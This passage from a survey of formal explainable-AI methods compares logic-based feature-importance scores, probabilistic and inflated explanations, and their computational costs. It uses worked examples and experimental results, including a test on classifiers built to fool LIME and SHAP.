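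The features again join in every possible order, and in each order all the credit goes to the feature that completes a sufficient set. Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed the same calculation in 1954 to measure voting power. Voters join a coalition one by one, and a voter's power is the share of orders in which her vote turns the coalition into a majority.

In the model with three features, x₁ completes the sufficient set in all six orders, so it scores 1 and the other two features score 0. Work experience and good grades each score 1/3 for the university applicant who has all four features, and a first application and a passed exam each score 1/6.

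Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature scores 0 in this game exactly when it is irrelevant. Renaming or renumbering the outputs does not change the scores, as long as outputs that differed from the predicted one still do. This makes the game suitable for classes with no natural order, but it also means that the scores do not reflect the size of a change in the output. In the model with three features, x₁ scores 1 whether the alternative output is slightly higher or a thousand times higher. For a model that predicts prices or risks, this leaves out important information.

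Contrastive explanations give the same scores. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if changing its features can alter the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A set is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside it cannot alter the prediction. The feature that completes a sufficient set in one order is therefore the feature that makes a change possible in the reverse order, so averaging over all orders gives each feature the same score in both games.

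### Counting explanations

Other researchers skip the game and work directly from the list of explanations. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, start from the problem of having several. A bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three explanations. If the bank shows her only the one about age and purpose, she cannot tell whether her credit score mattered at all. They therefore combine all the explanations into one score per feature, in three ways:

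- **The Holler–Packel index** is the number of explanations that contain the feature.
- **The Deegan–Packel index** also adds up the explanations that contain the feature, but an explanation with k features counts only 1/k.
- **The responsibility index** is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature.

The first two also come from the study of voting power, and the third from work on causation. Yu and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same scores. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) defines a feature's attribution as the proportion of abductive explanations that contain it, and a weighted version takes their length into account. These two scores are the first two indices divided by the number of explanations.

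The table compares all these scores for the applicant with four features and for the model with three.

| Score | W and G, each | F and E, each | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, exact | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| Sufficient-set game | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal feature attribution | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

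All the logic-based scores correct the error shown by the counterexample. For the university applicant, SHAP already gives the same order as most of them, and the simple proportion does worst. It scores all four features equally because each occurs in two of the three explanations, although work experience and good grades together are enough without the other two. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which applies formal feature attribution to another kind of model, calls the proportion an "unbiased" measure of influence. The proportion uses every explanation, but weighting them equally is a choice that favours features occurring in many long explanations.

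Biradar and colleagues defend each index with axioms, as Shapley did. All three indices give irrelevant features a score of 0 and do not depend on how the features are numbered. The Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices also satisfy minimal monotonicity, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the feature keeps all its explanations and gains new ones. Biradar and colleagues prove that no index can satisfy these three conditions and also produce scores that always add up to 1.

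The scores in the sufficient-set game always add up to 1, so the game has to violate one of the conditions, and the university example shows which one. An applicant with only work experience and good grades has the single explanation {W, G}, and each of the two features scores 1/2. For the applicant with all four features, work experience keeps that explanation and gains {W, F, E}, but its score falls to 1/3 because the credit is now split among more features. One can see this as a fair division or as a defect, and the axioms alone don't settle which view is right.

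### Costs and experiments

All these scores are hard to compute exactly. The indices require the full list of explanations, and a single decision by even a naive Bayes classifier can have tens of thousands. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) therefore proposes a method that gives an estimate whenever it is stopped. The sufficient-set game doesn't require the list, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing its scores is NP-hard even for the circuits on which ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time.

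They also suggest a partial repair that adds little computation, which is to replace the model's output with 1 if it equals the prediction and with 0 otherwise, and then run SHAP as usual. In the model with three features, the exact scores become 1/2, 0 and 0. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the repaired version did so for none. The repair removes problems caused by the size of the outputs, but it cannot help a model whose outputs are already 0 and 1. In the four-feature example with the input of four zeros, it only reverses the signs, and x₁ still has the highest score.

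Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on models designed to fool LIME and SHAP. Such a model first checks whether an input looks like a real person. If it does, the model decides by race alone; otherwise, it uses harmless invented features, and this is the behaviour that LIME and SHAP mostly sample. On the COMPAS data, with two invented features, the share of test cases in which each method ranked race first was:

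| Model designed to fool | The tool it targets | Responsibility | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| SHAP | 42% | 95% | 87% | 87% |

The indices expose the bias more reliably. The responsibility index's figures are less decisive than they look, because the index allows ties and also ranked each invented feature first in about 60 per cent of cases. To compute the indices, Biradar and colleagues had to list every explanation of every test case, which would be impractical for many larger models.

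For larger models, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé built nuSHAP, which estimates the scores of the sufficient-set game from random orderings of the features. For complex models it checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so its scores have the same limits as other sample-based explanations. In a comparison Létoffé and colleagues reported in 2026, nuSHAP used the inputs that SHAP had sampled. It took 49 seconds per handwritten digit on average, compared with 281 for SHAP. On the Adult dataset it took 1.9 seconds, compared with 3.4 for SHAP. It was slower on the smallest datasets, where it took 1.5 seconds and SHAP took 0.1 or less.

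They also measured how closely the two tools agree on the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the first few places. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is true of the digits, where the average overlap was 0, and close to true of several other datasets. But the overlap was about 0.7 for one small dataset and 0.84 for the iris flowers, where two random rankings of the four features would overlap by less than 0.5. The tools agree fairly well on some simple models and hardly at all on images with hundreds of pixels. Because the tools estimate different quantities, their disagreement does not show that either ranking is wrong.

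## Shortening and widening explanations for human readers

Scores condense many explanations into one number per feature, but only an explanation itself guarantees the prediction, and it can be long. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, computed abductive explanations for random forests trained on 17 datasets. Their average length ranged from 2.2 of 9 features on the lending data to 21.5 of 34 on the ionosphere data.

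The length also depends on whether one counts features or conditions. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) counts conditions, and one feature can appear in several because a forest compares it with many thresholds. On the compas data, its exact explanations averaged 33 conditions, while those of Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva averaged 5.6 features. The forests also differed, but 33 conditions is still long for a reader. Anchors gave two or three conditions on the same kinds of data.

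Researchers often justify limiting an explanation's length by citing George Miller's 1956 finding that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, even credit Miller with the view that explanations of more than nine features are probably too large. But Miller studied how people remember lists and tell sounds apart, and the reader of an explanation can reread it instead of memorizing it. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, cite later psychological work with a tighter limit of four or five variables that people can reason about together, a task closer to understanding a prediction.

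Domain constraints shorten explanations by excluding impossible inputs, and majoritary reasons make short explanations faster to find. Both keep the guarantee that the prediction holds for every possible input matching the explanation. Of two other approaches, one allows exceptions and the other replaces single values with ranges.

### Allowing a few exceptions

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, weakened the guarantee from all inputs to a share δ of them. A set of features A qualifies if

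P(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ A) ≥ δ

All combinations of the free features count as equally likely. If δ is 1, A is a sufficient set. The probability on the left is what Anchors calls precision, but Anchors usually estimates it under a different distribution of inputs.

For the university applicant with all four features, the explanations depend on the share as follows:

| Share required | Sets from which no feature can be removed |
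|---|---|
| 100% | {W, G}, {W, F, E}, {F, E, G} |
| 75% | all six pairs |
| 60% | {W}, {G}, {F, E} |
| 50% | {W}, {F}, {E}, {G} |
| 35% | the empty set |

At 75 per cent no explanation needs more than two features, but there are now six explanations instead of three.

The reduction can be much larger. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes/no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the model outputs "yes" if the total is at least 1,250. If all features are "yes", every sufficient set must contain the first feature and at least 250 others. Yet fixing only the first feature preserves the prediction for more than 99.9999 per cent of inputs, because about half of the other 999 features will be "yes" by chance.

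This example also depends heavily on treating all combinations as equally likely. If each of the other features were "yes" for only one real input in ten, their total would be about 100, and fixing the first feature would almost never be enough. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that a 95 per cent explanation of a rejected loan means that 95 per cent of applicants with the same profile would also be rejected, but this is true only if real applicants are spread evenly over the combinations.

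### When fixing a feature lowers the share

The deletion algorithm relies on the fact that adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Probabilistic explanations do not have this property. Take a function of two yes/no features that is 0 only at (1, 0), and explain its output of 1 at (1, 1):

| Features fixed | Share of inputs with output 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1 |
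| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |

Fixing x₁ at 1 lowers the share from 3/4 to 1/2, because it excludes two inputs with the right output and keeps the only one with the wrong output. Suppose we require a share of at least 3/4 and start the deletion algorithm with both features fixed. If we free x₂ first, the share falls to 1/2, so we fix x₂ again. We can then free x₁, and the algorithm stops with {x₂}, although the share would be 3/4 with neither feature fixed.

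A second pass would free x₂, but repeated passes do not always help. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree with three features that outputs 0 if exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), the share is 5/8 with no feature fixed, 1/2 with one or two fixed, and 1 with all three fixed. If the share must be at least 5/8, freeing any single feature fails, but freeing all three at once succeeds.

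Researchers distinguish between locally minimal sets, which stop qualifying as explanations if any single feature is removed, and subset-minimal sets, which have no smaller subset that qualifies. The two are the same for abductive explanations, but an algorithm may have to examine every subset to find a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation.

### How hard the search is

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a logical circuit has a qualifying set of at most k features is NP^PP-complete for any δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. NP^PP contains problems that combine a search among candidates with a hard counting problem for each candidate. The result carries over to neural networks because they can represent such circuits.

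Approximation does not help much. Sampling makes the counting easier if a small error in the share is acceptable, but the search remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning all the features gives a set at most d times the smallest size, so no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than that on every model.

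Probabilistic explanations are hard to compute even for decision trees. A fast algorithm can find an abductive explanation for a tree, but Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find either a smallest probabilistic explanation or one with no smaller qualifying subset. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that the smallest size is also hard to approximate. Exceptions include monotone trees, where the deletion algorithm works when one explains a positive prediction and tries only the features that support it.

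Linear models are the most favourable case. Computing a share exactly is hard for them, but Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast algorithm that allows a small error ε in the threshold. It sorts the features by how strongly they support the prediction, as in naive Bayes, and adds them in that order until a sample indicates that the share is high enough. Sampling can give the wrong answer only when the true share is very close to the threshold. To make this unlikely, the algorithm first picks a threshold at random between δ − ε and δ + ε. The researchers argue that a bank's customer would not care whether an explanation holds for 95 or 94.9997 per cent of applicants, but would notice extra features.

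### Shorter explanations for trees and naive Bayes

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, looked for algorithms fast enough in practice. For a decision tree, they count the inputs on each path. Their example tree has three features with four, four and two values, and the input to explain is (4, 4, 2). One abductive explanation is {x₁, x₃}. If we fix only x₃, sixteen inputs remain. Three paths to the predicted class contain 3, 3 and 9 of them, and a path to the other class contains one. The predicted class therefore holds for 15/16 of these inputs, or 93.75 per cent, so x₃ alone is enough if we require 93 per cent.

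For naive Bayes, the method rounds the logarithms to whole numbers and builds a table. Each row adds one feature and lists how many combinations of values give each possible total, calculated from the previous row's counts. The running time depends on the size of the whole numbers, so coarser rounding makes the method faster.

One of their classifiers predicts whether a radio listener is young from whether she likes each of five stations. For a listener who likes only stations 1 and 5, the classifier predicts "young", and stations 1, 2 and 5 form an abductive explanation. Letting station 2 vary along with stations 3 and 4 gives eight combinations, and the prediction changes for only one of them, a listener who likes all five stations. Fixing only {1, 5} therefore keeps the prediction in 87.5 per cent of combinations. Dropping station 1 as well would lower this share to 75 per cent, so {1,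 5} is the result at a threshold of 85 per cent.

The table gives the average number of features in the smallest explanations of decision trees:

| Dataset | All inputs | 95% | 90% | Actual share at the 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 92.4% |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 95.4% |
| adult | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 94.6% |
| letter | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 97.7% |

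Allowing one exception in ten shortened the spambase explanations a lot, but it removed only about one feature from the adult explanations and half a feature from the letter explanations. The reductions were larger for some naive Bayes classifiers. On the agaricus data, abductive explanations averaged 10.3 features. When Izza and colleagues shortened those with more than seven, the average over all explanations fell to 5.3 at a threshold of 95 per cent and to 4.0 at 90 per cent.

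The deletion algorithm did almost as well on trees as the exact search, even though its guarantee no longer holds there. Its explanations were at most 0.2 features longer on average and took about 0.01 seconds, while the exact search averaged up to 18 seconds. At least 96 per cent of its explanations had no smaller qualifying subset. The published algorithm makes only one pass, which does not always achieve even local minimality, as the two-feature example shows. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would fix this and add little running time.

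### Forests and small neural networks

The share cannot be counted this easily for a forest or a neural network, so Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva estimate it. For forests, they draw random inputs. About 740 are enough to estimate one share to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however many features there are. For binarized neural networks, which need a higher precision, they use an approximate model counter. Both methods start from an abductive explanation and try to remove its features one by one.

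| Model | Data | Abductive explanation | Probabilistic explanation | Share required | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | ionosphere | 21.5 | 2.9 | 95% | 6.6 s |
| Random forest | German credit | 12.3 | 3.2 | 95% | 5.4 s |
| Random forest | soybean | 15.6 | 8.9 | 95% | 4.1 s |
| Random forest | parity5+5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 95% | 0.4 s |
| Binarized network | digits 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 99% | 345 s |
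| Binarized network | digits 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 99% | 28 s |

On the ionosphere data, an explanation with about three features holds for an estimated 96 per cent of inputs, so most of the other eighteen or nineteen features only rule out rare exceptions. By contrast, shortening an explanation gains almost nothing for a parity function, which returns "yes" when an odd number of certain features are "yes". Changing any one of those features reverses the answer, so an explanation that leaves out even one holds for only half of inputs.

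For forests, this method is similar to Anchors. Both estimate a rule's precision from samples, and neither rules out exceptions. The main differences are that Izza and colleagues start from a set that a solver has proved sufficient and sample evenly from the whole feature space. For the 0-and-8 network, the counter was also too slow to finish 11 of 100 tests.

### Fixing the length in advance

One can also fix the number of features first and then look for the most reliable explanation of that length. Koriche and colleagues do this with explanations that give each chosen feature a weight. In their example, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8 per cent. The explanation is that her low level of debt takes 3 points off the rate and her short credit history adds 11. The weighted sum must equal the model's output for the applicant, and at most k weights may be nonzero.

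Finding the most reliable explanation of this kind for a neural network is NP^PP-hard. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise an error that is easier to estimate, the average squared gap between the weighted sum and the model's output on random inputs. They prove that the error they want to reduce, measured on inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance, is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times this average, where σ sets how closely the random inputs cluster around the instance. If k is 5 and all inputs are equally likely (σ = 0), the factor is 32, so the bound is weak. With the same k and σ = 3, each changed feature makes an input about 20 times less likely, and the factor is only 1.3.

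The methods need only the model's outputs, so they work for any model with yes/no features. They consistently came closer to this goal than LIME did. But as with distance-restricted explanations, a tight bound applies only near the instance.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) applies the probabilistic idea to contrastive explanations, so they only need to change the prediction with some probability. It also defines versions that explain a whole model by averaging over its inputs.

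### Replacing a value with a range

Replacing single values with ranges keeps an explanation's full guarantee. In Ji and Darwiche's example, a decision tree predicts whether patients are susceptible to a disease. Susan is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight, and the tree predicts that she is susceptible. One abductive explanation is "age 55 or over and blood type A". The prediction would be the same if she had blood type B, so "age 55 or over and blood type A or B" also guarantees it. This wider explanation uses the same two features, covers more patients and shows that the prediction does not require type A.

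Ranges also make contrastive explanations more precise. Susan's blood type and weight together form a contrastive explanation, and there are six ways to change both. Only three of them change the answer:

| New blood type | Normal weight | Underweight |
|---|---|---|
| B | yes | yes |
| AB | no | yes |
| O | no | no |

The ordinary explanation does not distinguish between these six cases. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, therefore replaced the complete reason with the general reason. This is the weakest formula that guarantees the decision and uses only conditions that the instance meets, including conditions that allow several values. For Susan, it yields two conditions on blood type and weight:

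- blood type A, B or AB, or overweight
- blood type A or B, or not of normal weight

Breaking either condition changes the answer to "no", whatever her new values are. For yes/no features, the general reason is the same as the complete reason, and it too takes linear time to compute from a suitable circuit.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) starts from one abductive explanation and enlarges the range of each feature as far as the guarantee allows, without requiring a circuit. The student from the earlier example, who got a B with 8 in the exam, 6 for homework and 4 for the project, has the abductive explanation "exam 8 and project 4". Enlarging the exam range first gives roughly 7.8 to 8.8, because a lower score could lead to a C and a higher one to an A, depending on the homework. The project score can then be anything below 9. Together, these two ranges form the inflated explanation,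 which is more useful to another student than two exact scores.

The result can depend on which feature one enlarges first. *Logic for Explainable AI* has an example with age and body-mass index (BMI), each divided into numbered intervals. For a person in age interval 3 and BMI interval 3, two explanations are possible:

- age interval 2 or 3, and BMI interval 3 or 4
- age interval 3, and BMI interval 2, 3 or 4

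Enlarging the age range first gives the first explanation, and enlarging the BMI range first gives the second. In both, neither range can grow further. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025) chooses between such explanations by searching for the one that covers the most feature space. If all the intervals are equally large, that is the first explanation, which covers four combinations of intervals, while the second covers three.

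### Choosing among valid explanations

Users can choose between explanations by coverage or by length, and these criteria can favor different explanations, as they did for the patient with a head injury. Users can also rank the features, and the deletion algorithm then tries to free the least wanted ones first. A loan applicant could use this to ask for an explanation in terms of things she can change. If no explanation uses only those features, the algorithm keeps others only where it has to.

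Showing every relevant feature avoids the choice between explanations but makes the length problem worse. In the random forests of Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, all 21 features of the German credit data occurred in some explanation of a typical decision, as did 33 of 34 on the ionosphere data and 34 of 35 on the soybean data. A reader therefore learns very little about these models from knowing that a feature is relevant. When the researchers shortened these lists at a threshold of 95 per cent, 3.4, 2.9 and 8.7 features remained, respectively. These lengths are almost the same as when they started from a single abductive explanation, but the features can differ, so shortening doesn't settle which explanation a person should see.

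That question needs experiments with readers, and there is little direct evidence. Izza and colleagues cite Miller to call explanations of seven features, plus or minus two, succinct. They measure length, precision and running time. Koriche and colleagues measure errors and running time, and they support short explanations by citing experiments from 2018 and 2019 by Menaka Narayanan, Isaac Lage and their co-authors. Participants in those experiments answered questions about sets of "if … then" rules and generally took longer when the rules were more complex.

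Those experiments support the general preference for simplicity, but they did not compare a twelve-feature explanation that always holds with a three-feature one that holds for 95 per cent of inputs. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but readers must also understand the percentage, and they could easily mistake it for the share of real people to whom the explanation applies.
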